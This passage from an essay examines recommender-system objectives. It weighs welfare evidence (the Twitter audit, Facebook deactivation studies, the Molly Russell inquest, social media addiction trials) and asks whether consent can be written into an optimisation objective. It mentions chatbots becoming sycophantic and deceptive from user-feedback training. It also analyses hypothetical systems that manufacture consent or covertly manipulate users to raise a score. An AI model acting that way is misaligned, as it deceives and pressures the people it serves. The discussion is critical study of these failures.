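The 53% comes from a limiting case in which fans become vanishingly rare and their enjoyment rises in proportion. If one user in a hundred is a fan, a niche item has to be worth 99 to that person when a popular one is worth 1, which is true of very few videos. In simulations with less extreme assumptions, where the platform also starts with no knowledge of values, some exploration is still beneficial when fans are rare, but the size of the benefit varies. Near the peak of engagement, a different policy loses the platform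 very little engagement and can make a large difference to some users, and this asymmetry is easier to believe than the 53%.

### What the Twitter audit found

These models show how a gap could open, and Milli and colleagues measured one in an audit of Twitter. Between 11 and 27 February 2023 they recruited Twitter users in the United States through an online platform for paid survey work. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranker chose for each person, while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each participant both sets, mixed together in random order, and asked about every tweet.

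For each tweet, the 806 participants said whether they wanted more like it, what emotions the author was expressing and what they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also judged the slant and said how the tweet left them feeling about each side. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings of the chronological tweets typically vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

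| Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Anxiety felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Sadness felt by readers | +0.09 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
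| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see more such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see more such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked, which is evidence against critics who expected users to hate their feeds. But a difference of 0.06 is very small for a system with so much data about each user, and the algorithm did worse than simple recency at choosing political tweets. Among those tweets, it amplified anger more than any other emotion, by 0.75 SD in what authors expressed and 0.37 SD in what readers felt.

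Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranker would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that pleasant feelings bring people back, so A/B tests would favour rankings that produce them. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions, and this was the only one of the five hypotheses that failed.

The researchers then ran an analysis they had not registered in advance. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and built a new timeline from the top ten. This stated-preference timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. It was also more one-sided, because nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. People who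 get the tweets they ask for may therefore hear less from those they disagree with. That matters a good deal to other citizens, and to the reader's own welfare on an objective list theory that includes knowledge.

The side effect may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranker had already picked. Civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce in that pool. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of non-hostile tweets instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no more tweets from their own side.

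The audit took one snapshot of each feed and cannot show lasting effects. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm did not significantly change users' feelings about the other party, measured up to three months later. Wanting more tweets like a particular one is also a fairly narrow preference, since a person could like every tweet in their feed and still wish they had never joined Twitter.

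### Evidence that personalisation benefits people

Defenders of recommender systems can point to better results elsewhere. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the choices of two million Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. They estimated that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the type of algorithm it used a decade earlier, by 12% if it ranked titles by popularity, and by 16% if it picked them at random. They checked the model against a randomised experiment that changed how often different categories appeared, and its predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch.

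Netflix's current system also led people to watch a more varied selection than the older algorithm or the popularity ranking would have. It clearly differs from the popular-items-only policy that Besbes and colleagues describe, although the largest gains went to moderately popular titles rather than very niche ones.

Engagement in this study means watching a title for a set number of minutes. Its relation to welfare is in doubt, so a 12% gain cannot by itself show that people are better off. Zielnicki and colleagues, nearly all of them Netflix employees, say that higher retention should reflect some benefit to consumers, but they sensibly decline to make precise claims about its value to users. Still, Netflix depends heavily on people deciding each month that the service is worth paying for, and that decision takes more thought than letting the next episode start.

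*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues at the online furniture shop Wayfair. They estimated the *consumer surplus* from personalised rankings, meaning what purchases are worth to buyers beyond the price. The gains over a uniform bestseller list were substantial but uneven. Economists infer surplus from choices, so this too is a revealed-preference measure. But few people buy furniture on impulse and then struggle to stop, so furniture has low moreishness, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, and choices are a much better guide to welfare there than in a stream of short videos.

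There is also a theoretical reason to expect personalisation to help. When supply is limited, as with flats or restaurant tables, a public ranking mostly changes who gets the best ones. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) shows that rankings cannot raise average welfare in such a market, whereas personalised recommendations can, by matching people to things that suit their individual tastes. When supply is unlimited, both can help. These results assume that the recommendations carry information about what each person values, so they provide little evidence about personalisation that aims at clicks.

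All of this evidence compares one way of ordering items with another. Even if a personalised feed is the best version of a product, people might still be better off using the product less.

### Paying people to stop

Randomised experiments address that possibility directly by having some people give up a platform. They are much more informative than surveys comparing heavy users with light users, because unhappiness may lead people to use social media as well as result from it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard non-experimental methods gave biased answers when applied to its own data, and that the direction of the bias was unpredictable.

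Two of the lead authors had published an earlier experiment in 2020, which randomised 2,897 Facebook users. Deactivation helped people more if they started in a worse emotional state. The later study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. It ran before the American presidential election of November 2020. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups would feel part of a deactivation study and their answers would not differ for that reason alone.

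Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but the Instagram result does not meet the study's significance threshold after adjustment for the many outcomes tested.

These effects are small. The Facebook effect would move a person from the median to just above the 52nd percentile. Averaged over the two platforms and three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one step, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite, so leaving Facebook achieved a little over a fifth as much. An effect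 this small doesn't support the idea that Facebook makes the typical adult miserable, but it still matters when spread over a very large number of users. The benefits also varied between groups and were larger for young women who left Instagram.

The experiment mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers, because people who left either platform spent most of the freed time on other apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes less per day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only nine minutes. Those who left Instagram didn't measurably reduce their total. If the other apps have similar drawbacks, the effect of using social media as a whole could be larger than the effect measured for either platform. It could also be smaller if the other apps benefit people.

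The result may not generalise for other reasons. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, and only those willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week could take part. Participants knew what they had given up, which may have influenced their answers. The election may also have affected the result, but more politically active people did not benefit significantly more from leaving, and only about 6% of what people saw on Facebook that year concerned politics.

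People value Facebook enough to need paying to leave, yet they feel slightly better once they have left. After their paid week off, about 90% of the comparison group were back on the platform on any given day. Facebook may give people things they want that do not show up as happiness, such as news of relatives or invitations to events, and a desire theorist would count those towards welfare. People may also be poor at predicting how they will feel, or may return out of habit or because everyone they know is still there. The experiment removed one person at a time, so it cannot show how people would fare if their friends left with them.

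### Project Mercury

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had also run its own experiment. American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies obtained internal documents about it, and their court filings became news in November 2025. According to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Morris's *Allegations against Meta* adds that the project began in 2019 and was meant to explore the apps' effects on well-being, polarisation, news habits and daily social life.

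The filings allege that Meta then cancelled further work instead of publishing the findings. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that Meta said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. At least one employee privately insisted that they were valid. HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* includes Meta's reply that it stopped the study because of methodological flaws, and that it has long done research and acted to protect teenagers.

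The press accounts of the filings give no effect sizes, so Project Mercury adds little to what is known about how much Facebook affects people. Meta's objection is also reasonable in principle, since participants who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better simply because they expect to. But the usual response to a flawed experiment is to run a better one, and Meta helped to do so that same year. Its researchers co-authored the 2020 election experiment under an agreement that gave the outside academics final control of the analysis and prevented Meta from blocking publication. That study had its comparison group deactivate their accounts for a time too, and it found an effect in the same direction.

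If the allegations are accurate, Meta had some evidence on welfare and chose not to pursue it, at least in this project. It would then be harder to argue that the company's metrics leave out welfare only because it is difficult to measure. Measuring it is still difficult, though. A one-week experiment can show whether Facebook as a whole makes people feel worse, but not which of 1,500 posts a ranker should put at the top.

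## Suffering that averages hide

Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Facebook improved by an average of 0.060 standard deviations on an index of emotional well-being. That average could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that 97% felt no different while 3% improved by two standard deviations, about seven times what psychological treatment usually achieves. The second possibility would mean that Facebook seriously harms about one user in thirty, rather than being a minor nuisance to everybody.

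Low average welfare and suffering are separate problems. *Suffering* here means severe pain or distress in a particular person. Everyone in a population can be mildly bored without anyone suffering, and a population can be cheerful on average while some people in it are suffering.

### A change that passes its test

Suppose a platform tests a new ranking on 1,000 users. The ranking makes 990 users better off by one unit of welfare each and ten worse off by 50 units each. The gains total 990 and the losses 500, so the average change is +0.49 units. A platform that judged the ranking by average welfare would adopt it, even if it could measure welfare perfectly. Using the median instead would make the change look better still, because the median user gains a full unit. A larger test would not help either, because it would only estimate the same average more precisely.

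The engineers also could not look up the ten, because each person in a randomised test gets only one version and nobody observes how that person would have fared under the other. They can check whether more people are doing very badly in one group than in the other, but only if they have a measure of doing very badly and think to compare it.

### Whether gains to some can cancel losses to others

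The ten people who lose get nothing from the gains of the 990. John Rawls made the best-known version of this complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It makes sense to accept a painful hour at the dentist for years without toothache, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians, who favour whatever produces the most total welfare, extend this reasoning to a whole society as though its members were one person. Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", a point philosophers now call the *separateness of persons*.

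T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives the example of a worker, Jones, who is in severe pain after an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing Jones at once would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must do so anyway, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint comes close to Jones's.

Aggregationists, who think that many small gains can outweigh a large loss, reply that nearly everyone accepts such trades. Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that lower speed limits would save lives while mildly inconveniencing a great many drivers, yet few people think governments must keep lowering them as long as that trade is available. Another reply draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed judging a society as if one had an equal chance of being anyone in it. A user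 with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 has a 99% chance of gaining one unit and a 1% chance of losing 50. The expected gain is again 0.49, so the user could reasonably take the gamble.

That second reply is weaker for feeds than for roads, because it works best when everyone faces a similar risk. If the ten were already depressed, or were thirteen years old, they never had a 99% chance of gaining from the change, and someone who knew their circumstances could have predicted that. The speed-limit argument is harder to answer. Any platform with a billion users will contribute to some terrible outcomes, and a rule against every change that harms someone would forbid nearly all changes, including ones that prevent other people's suffering.

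*Prioritarianism*, which Derek Parfit set out in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), lies between these positions. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the example, the change fails if each unit the ten lose counts for more than 1.98 times as much as each unit the others gain. One way to set the weights is to pass each person's welfare through a curve that flattens as welfare rises, and add up the results. Suppose everyone starts at 60, so the winners move to 61 and the losers fall to 10.

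| Curve | Total gain of the 990 | Total loss of the 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 990 | 500 | Adopt |
| Square root | 63.6 | 45.8 | Adopt |
| Natural logarithm | 16.4 | 17.9 | Reject |

Both curves favour the worst off, but only one counts this change as an improvement, and no experiment on users could show which curve is right. With 1,100 winners instead of 990, the change would be an improvement under the logarithm too. Prioritarians therefore still let enough small gains outweigh a disaster, which Scanlon would not accept. But applying any of these views except the plain sum requires knowing how badly the worst-off people are doing, which an average does not show.

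### Counting views and counting people

Meta's published safety figures show how a choice of metric can hide people who are doing badly. Its main measure is *prevalence*, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. Meta estimates this by having reviewers label a sample. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta reported that five or six of every 10,000 views on Instagram were of bullying and harassment.

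Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned to Instagram as a consultant, worked on an internal survey that same year. It asked users whether they had ever had certain bad experiences on Instagram, and whether any had happened in the past seven days. Among those under 16, in the past seven days, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, 26% had had a bad experience from seeing hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts. Béjar sent findings from the survey to Meta's leaders in October 2021 and described them to a United States Senate subcommittee two years later.

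Meta has replied, correctly, that prevalence figures and user surveys measure different things, and their results can differ widely. Suppose 5.5 views in 10,000 are of bullying and are spread among users by chance. Among users who see 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, about 54% will see at least one bullying post in a given week. If the bullying is concentrated instead, the same prevalence could mean that one user in a hundred finds it in 5.5% of the posts they see and the rest see none. Prevalence is the same in both cases because it measures bullying's share of all views, however those views are distributed among users.

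The two measures also apply different standards. A post that makes a fourteen-year-old despise her body may break no rule, so it adds nothing to prevalence. Prevalence also misses a stranger's private message, because it is based on views of public posts. The survey has weaknesses too. People may misremember when something happened, and those with strong feelings may be more willing to answer. It also counts a teenager who deleted a crude message and forgot it the same as one who was frightened for months. A survey of this kind can find people whom prevalence misses, but to detect suffering it would also need questions about how bad the experience was and how long its effects lasted.

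### What Molly Russell was shown

Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old from Harrow in London, died in November 2017. The inquest into her death, which ended in September 2022, is one of the most detailed public examinations of what recommender systems showed a single user. In her last six months, Molly saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram. About 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, which is 13% of the total but more than eleven a day.

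The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that the platforms' algorithms had led to binges of images, videos and text, some of which the algorithms had selected without her asking. Pinterest, an app for collecting images, had also sent her emails promoting posts about depression. A Pinterest executive accepted at the inquest that the site had not been safe when she used it.

After hearing the companies' witnesses, Walker concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. This was a finding about cause, although an inquest does not decide who is legally liable and nobody can know what would have happened to Molly with a different feed.

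Meta's witness, Elizabeth Lagone, apologised for posts Molly had seen that broke Instagram's rules, but defended many of the others as safe because they let people express their feelings. On that view, those posts would not have counted towards a prevalence figure. There is some case for allowing them, since a person in distress may find comfort in reading about someone else's. But the case for allowing one such post doesn't settle whether a system should select hundreds of them for a depressed child. In an engagement-based ranking, Molly's saves and likes would have made similar posts more likely to appear in her feed.

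### The Los Angeles verdict

A Los Angeles jury decided a similar question of causation in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health struggles (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). She sued the owners of Instagram and YouTube for negligence and, according to AEI, an American think tank, for negligently failing to warn her.

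Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends. They did this because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

After a five-week trial, the jury found that both companies' negligence had been a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found against Meta in a case brought by the state.

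Both companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. According to The American Bazaar (2026), she reasoned that Section 230 does not cover the companies' own design choices, and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she also rejected a free-speech defence under the First Amendment and found ample evidence for the punitive damages. Meta appealed in July, maintaining that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube would appeal too.

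Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a commentary by the technology writer Mike Masnick, argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The two are hard to separate in a recommender system. An endless feed of posts that nobody wanted to see would not hook anyone, so the effect of infinite scroll depends partly on what the ranker puts in it. Because the jurors had to set content aside, their verdict also provides little evidence about the kind of harm the coroner found in Molly Russell's case.

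The verdict does not show how common such harm is, because jurors in a civil case decide what is more likely than not for one person. A substantial factor also need not be the only cause. Further trials might have given a better idea of how common the harm is, since the Los Angeles court chose K.G.M.'s case as a *bellwether*, a test case meant to indicate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, counts more than 3,000 cases in the California proceeding and over 3,000 more in a federal one.

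But the companies have mostly settled. The next Los Angeles plaintiff, a Florida minor, reached confidential settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, and dropped his claims against Meta in July without payment, according to the Daily Journal, a Californian legal newspaper. Two more teenagers' cases were due to be tried together in the autumn, but all four companies settled. Snap did so on 2 November, during jury selection, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports. K.G.M.'s case is therefore still the only one in Los Angeles to reach a verdict. In September, Kuhl set the next round, of three cases, for 16 March 2027, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*.

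The federal cases have gone much the same way. The first test case brought by a school district settled in May, leaving hundreds of suits by other districts (Daily Journal, *States' social media addiction case against Meta set for Oakland trial*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, which stopped a trial in Oakland in its second week (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

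Settlements compensate some plaintiffs, but they are not admissions of liability. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that settling the test cases defeats their purpose as a statistical sample. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska thinks the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, because a plaintiff can rarely show that a specific feature harmed her. On this view, they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of a huge award from an unsympathetic jury.

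### The dispute over adolescents

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms adolescents in general. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. It compared each child with their own average, so stable differences between families could not explain the results. When children used social media more than usual, they tended to report more depressive symptoms a year later. More symptoms did not predict more use, which counts against the theory that unhappy children turn to their phones. The link was weak, and another change in a child's life, such as a falling-out with friends, might have caused both the extra use and the symptoms.

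A University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng used a similar method and reached the opposite conclusion. They followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester, aged 11 to 14, over three school years. Heavier use of social media did not predict more symptoms of anxiety or depression the following year in girls or boys. The American children were younger at the start, which might account for part of the difference in results. Both studies relied on children's own estimates of their use, and neither randomly assigned children to use social media more or less.

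Even if the Manchester result is right for the average pupil, some pupils could be badly hurt. If 5% of pupils got worse by one standard deviation, half improved by a tenth of one and the rest did not change, the average effect would be zero. Beyens and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*. They questioned 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week and estimated a separate effect for each. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. A single average would have described most of these teenagers poorly, but the sample was tiny and the study measured passing moods, so the 10% does not estimate how many teenagers come to serious harm.

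How a child uses social media may matter more than how long they use it. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors*, followed about 4,300 American children and asked whether they found it hard to stop using social media or felt upset without it. Children whose use was highly or increasingly compulsive had more than twice the risk of suicidal behaviour of those whose use was not, but total screen time at the start of the study did not predict it. Distress may lead to compulsive use, so this is weak evidence that compulsive use causes suicidal behaviour. But it suggests that studies that measure only hours online could miss the children most at risk.

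Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University quoted by Techdirt, similarly thinks that a small number of people cannot stop using social media even though it significantly impairs their lives. She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for them but is wrong for the vast majority. Masnick treats this as a reason to doubt the lawsuits. Her view is a good reason to doubt that the typical teenager is addicted, but it is compatible with K.G.M.'s claim, which was about one person. Nesi also argues that reserving the word for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable.

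A small average effect is possible whether or not a minority is badly hurt, so separate evidence is needed to show that such a minority exists. Detecting rare harms requires very large experiments. Suppose a change to a feed raised the share of users in severe distress from 2% to 3%. A test with about 3,800 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual threshold for significance. If the change raised the rate of a much rarer outcome from 10 to 15 in every 100,000, the test would need about 785,000 people in each group. Few university researchers could recruit that many, but a large platform could include them in an ordinary A/B test if it had an ethical way to measure the outcome and was willing to use it.

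## What consent is and whether an objective can express it

Consent concerns what other people may do to a person, whereas welfare and suffering concern how well that person's life goes. Ignoring whether someone consents can wrong them even if it leaves them better off.

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults can consent to acts that would otherwise violate their rights. The same surgical incision is treatment if the patient agreed to it and assault if the patient refused. Some philosophers call this effect the "moral magic" of consent.

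### When consent is valid

In medical ethics, consent is valid only if the person has enough information, decides voluntarily and is competent to decide, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Consent also covers an act only under a certain description, so someone who lets an app use their location for maps has not agreed to let the company sell that data. Patients can usually withdraw consent at any time.

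Philosophers disagree about whether valid consent requires people to understand the information they are given or only to have a fair chance to understand it. A clear one-page notice meets the weaker standard even if a user skips it, while forty pages of legal prose plausibly meet neither. It is less of an obstacle to consent when neither side knows the effects. Patients can give informed consent to a drug whose side effects nobody knows yet, so a platform unsure how a new feed affects people's moods could still get valid consent by telling users it is unsure.

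Consent is usually not voluntary if a person gives it because of a threat to make them seriously worse off than they are or should be. Lacking a good alternative doesn't by itself invalidate consent, since someone who would otherwise die can consent to taking a very unpleasant drug. By this test, "accept tracking or pay a small fee" may leave the user a voluntary choice, but "accept tracking or lose ten years of photographs" looks like a threat.

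The right to withdraw consent varies between areas of life. A patient can stop a treatment halfway, but someone who has sold a car can't demand it back. A feed that acts on a person every day for years seems closer to the treatment.

These conditions should be stricter when more is at stake. A busy nurse need not explain the remote risks of a clean needle. Fuller consent matters more when an intervention is risky, private or controversial, or when the person carrying it out has a conflict of interest and little supervision. A company could therefore change a typeface without consent but would need much fuller consent to try to change people's moods.

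### Preference, satisfaction, acquiescence and hypothetical consent

A preference is a state of mind, whereas medical consent requires some outward sign, such as a signature or an arm held out for an injection. People can want something they haven't agreed to, or agree to something they dread, such as chemotherapy. A recommender that correctly predicts that someone would like a video has information about their preference, but doesn't have their consent to show it to them.

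Satisfaction with an act comes after it, so it cannot authorise the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that language models will reliably predict that patients who refuse a treatment would be glad to have had it. Even then, most people would expect a doctor to accept a competent patient's refusal.

Acquiescence is a failure to object. It counts as tacit consent when everyone knows that silence means yes, as when a patient sees the needle coming and keeps still. People who don't know there is anything to object to have not tacitly consented, and users whose feed changes overnight are usually in this position.

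Hypothetical consent is the agreement someone would have given if asked. Doctors appeal to it when they treat an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody can discover in time. A company can rarely use that justification, because it can ask users who are already looking at its app.

### Two people with the same feed

Suppose a company builds a feed that lifts people's moods. It explains the feed to Ana, who agrees to try it, and switches Ben to the same feed without telling him. Both rise from 5 to 6 on a welfare scale. Many people would think the company wronged Ben but not Ana.

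An objective that depends only on welfare must score the two cases equally, because welfare is the same in both. Giving extra weight to the worst off or measuring welfare more accurately does not change this.

On an objective list theory, Ben could be worse off than Ana, because manipulation is bad for him even if he never discovers it. But if the example gave Ben a slightly larger lift in mood to make up the difference, the company would still not have asked him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no theory of well-being implies that consent always makes a patient's life better. It discusses some Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions because they believe their religion requires it, but who do not believe that a forced transfusion would send them to hell. Forcing one on such a patient could save their life without blighting it, but would still clearly breach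 the requirement of consent.

A utilitarian could instead deny that the company wronged Ben. On this view, consent matters because people are usually the best judges of their own good, and because companies that don't ask will eventually hurt someone. This supports a general rule of asking, since the company could not be sure that Ben would benefit. But it also implies that a company with a perfect forecast would not need to ask him. Those who find that unacceptable can appeal to *non-domination*, the idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control. The company could have raised or lowered Ben's mood, and he was merely lucky that it chose to raise it.

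The intuition about Ben is weaker for influences that resemble public health campaigns, which most people accept without giving individual consent. But an anti-smoking poster is in plain view and the same for everyone, whereas a feed that adapts to one person's reactions and conceals its purpose is more like treatment.

### Writing consent into the objective

Ana and Ben's case rules out only objectives that depend on welfare alone. An objective could also subtract a penalty for acting without permission:

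score = total welfare − c × (number of people acted on without consent)

If c is 2, Ana's case scores 6 and Ben's scores 4. Philosophers call this approach *consequentialising*. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever is relevant about an act under a moral theory and build it into the consequences. For example, if breaking promises is wrong, a broken promise makes the outcome worse. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible moral theory can take this form. Neth allows any amount of consequentialising in the true utility function, so that function can reflect fairness and justice, but he assumes that nobody can write it down.

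The case for handling consent in this way has three premises:

- A sufficiently detailed description of an outcome includes whether people consented.
- Some ranking of outcomes described in this way always favours acts that respect consent.
- A system that maximises a score based on that ranking will respect consent.

### Violating one person's consent to protect two

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a well-known objection to the idea that a ranking of outcomes can capture respect for rights. Nozick described a "utilitarianism of rights", which replaces the goal of maximising happiness with minimising rights violations. It would require someone to violate one person's rights if that prevented two similar violations by others. Nozick thought that rights work instead as *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, including the goal of reducing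 violations.

Suppose a con man is about to trick two users into giving him access to their accounts. A platform's system could stop him by covertly filling a third user's feed with alarming posts until she is frightened enough to report him. The score above falls by c if the system manipulates her and by 2c if it doesn't, so the system manipulates her. Raising c increases the score advantage of manipulating her.

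The usual answer is to make the ranking of outcomes relative to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example in which Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. A bystander may think two broken promises are worse than one, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promise, so he can rank the outcome in which he keeps it above the one in which he breaks it. The platform's objective can likewise count only violations that the system itself commits, which keeps the third user safe.

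Brown objects that agents with different rankings no longer share a single good they all ought to maximise. This objection matters to philosophers asking whether the result is still consequentialism, but much less to an engineer who needs an objective for one system. Brown also shows that an absolute ban cannot be consequentialised if it can leave someone with no permissible option. A complete ranking always puts at least one option first, so it cannot represent every option as wrong.

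Side constraints need not be absolute. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick's argument for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". A designer who prefers a moderate constraint could weight each violation by the system 100 times as heavily as one by someone else. The system would then violate one person's consent only to prevent more than 100 similar violations by others.

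Even an objective that counts only the system's own violations allows trades between them over time. Suppose a faulty update will cause the system to expose two users' private messages tomorrow unless it reads a third user's messages today. Many systems that plan ahead discount later penalties, for example by multiplying a penalty one step away by 0.9. Today's violation then carries a penalty of 1 and tomorrow's two carry a total of 1.8, so the system reads the messages. To rule this out, the designer must limit what the system may do now, regardless of which later violations it would prevent. Agent-relative ranking therefore handles Nozick's original case, but an objective added up over time still does not impose a side constraint.

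### Manufactured consent

A system can also respond to a term for consent in its objective by getting people to consent more often. Rewarding each "yes" is a mistake because it encourages the system to ask constantly and make refusal tiresome, and people are not better off for having agreed to more things.

A penalty for acting without consent is better, but it still gives the system an indirect incentive to pressure people into agreeing. Suppose that showing someone the mood-altering feed adds 5 to the objective, and doing so without a recorded "yes" subtracts 10. The system will show the feed only to people who agree. If 40% agree when it asks plainly and 90% agree when it pesters them, pestering raises the average score from 2 to 4.5 per person. The objective has no term for how the system got the "yes", so the quality of consent is an omitted attribute.

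Singh (2022) argues in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that people accept whatever privacy terms they see, because the terms are complex and not open to negotiation. This makes agreement easy to get under "notice and choice", the long-standing privacy practice in which a company need only disclose what it does with people's information and ask them to agree. Consent banners on websites work this way. A similar problem affects chatbots, which according to Neth become sycophantic and deceptive when developers train them on users' feedback, because users like the results.

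Defenders of consequentialising can reply that manufactured consent isn't consent. If the objective counted only informed and voluntary agreement, a "yes" obtained by pestering would add nothing to it. This is a good answer about the true utility function, but a working system receives clicks, and its designers must infer from them whether people understood and chose freely. Both sides can therefore be right, because an ideal objective could include consent, while any objective a company can compute will include a record of consent, which optimisation can produce without the consent itself.

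The reply also doesn't resolve a harder case, in which a system might change what people want until they agree sincerely, with full information and under no pressure. Neither the click nor their state of mind at that moment would then reveal a problem.

### What a reward can depend on

The outcomes that philosophers rank are usually entire possible worlds, which include the past and arguably what would have happened if people had chosen differently. The rewards used in machine learning usually depend on much less. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step it is in some state *s* and takes some action *a*, and it receives a reward R(s, a). It tries to maximise the expected value of

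R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Such a reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action and not on how the system got there.

Consent depends on the past, so a Markovian reward can miss it. If the state records only what is on Ben's screen, the reward cannot depend on whether he agreed to it last week. Designers can fix this by adding history to the state, such as a register of what each user agreed to, when, and whether they have withdrawn. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions a more general device, the reward machine, which attaches a small automaton to the reward so that the reward can depend on earlier events.

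Adding history does not help with tasks that depend on what is possible. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An agent can obey this instruction without ever going back. A reward that scores such a task needs a third input, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

They prove that for any modal task in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same order as the task does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the task is "vacuous", which they define as a modal task for which one ordinary reward would work everywhere. This second part follows almost immediately from that definition, so the result applies only to tasks that depend on what is possible.

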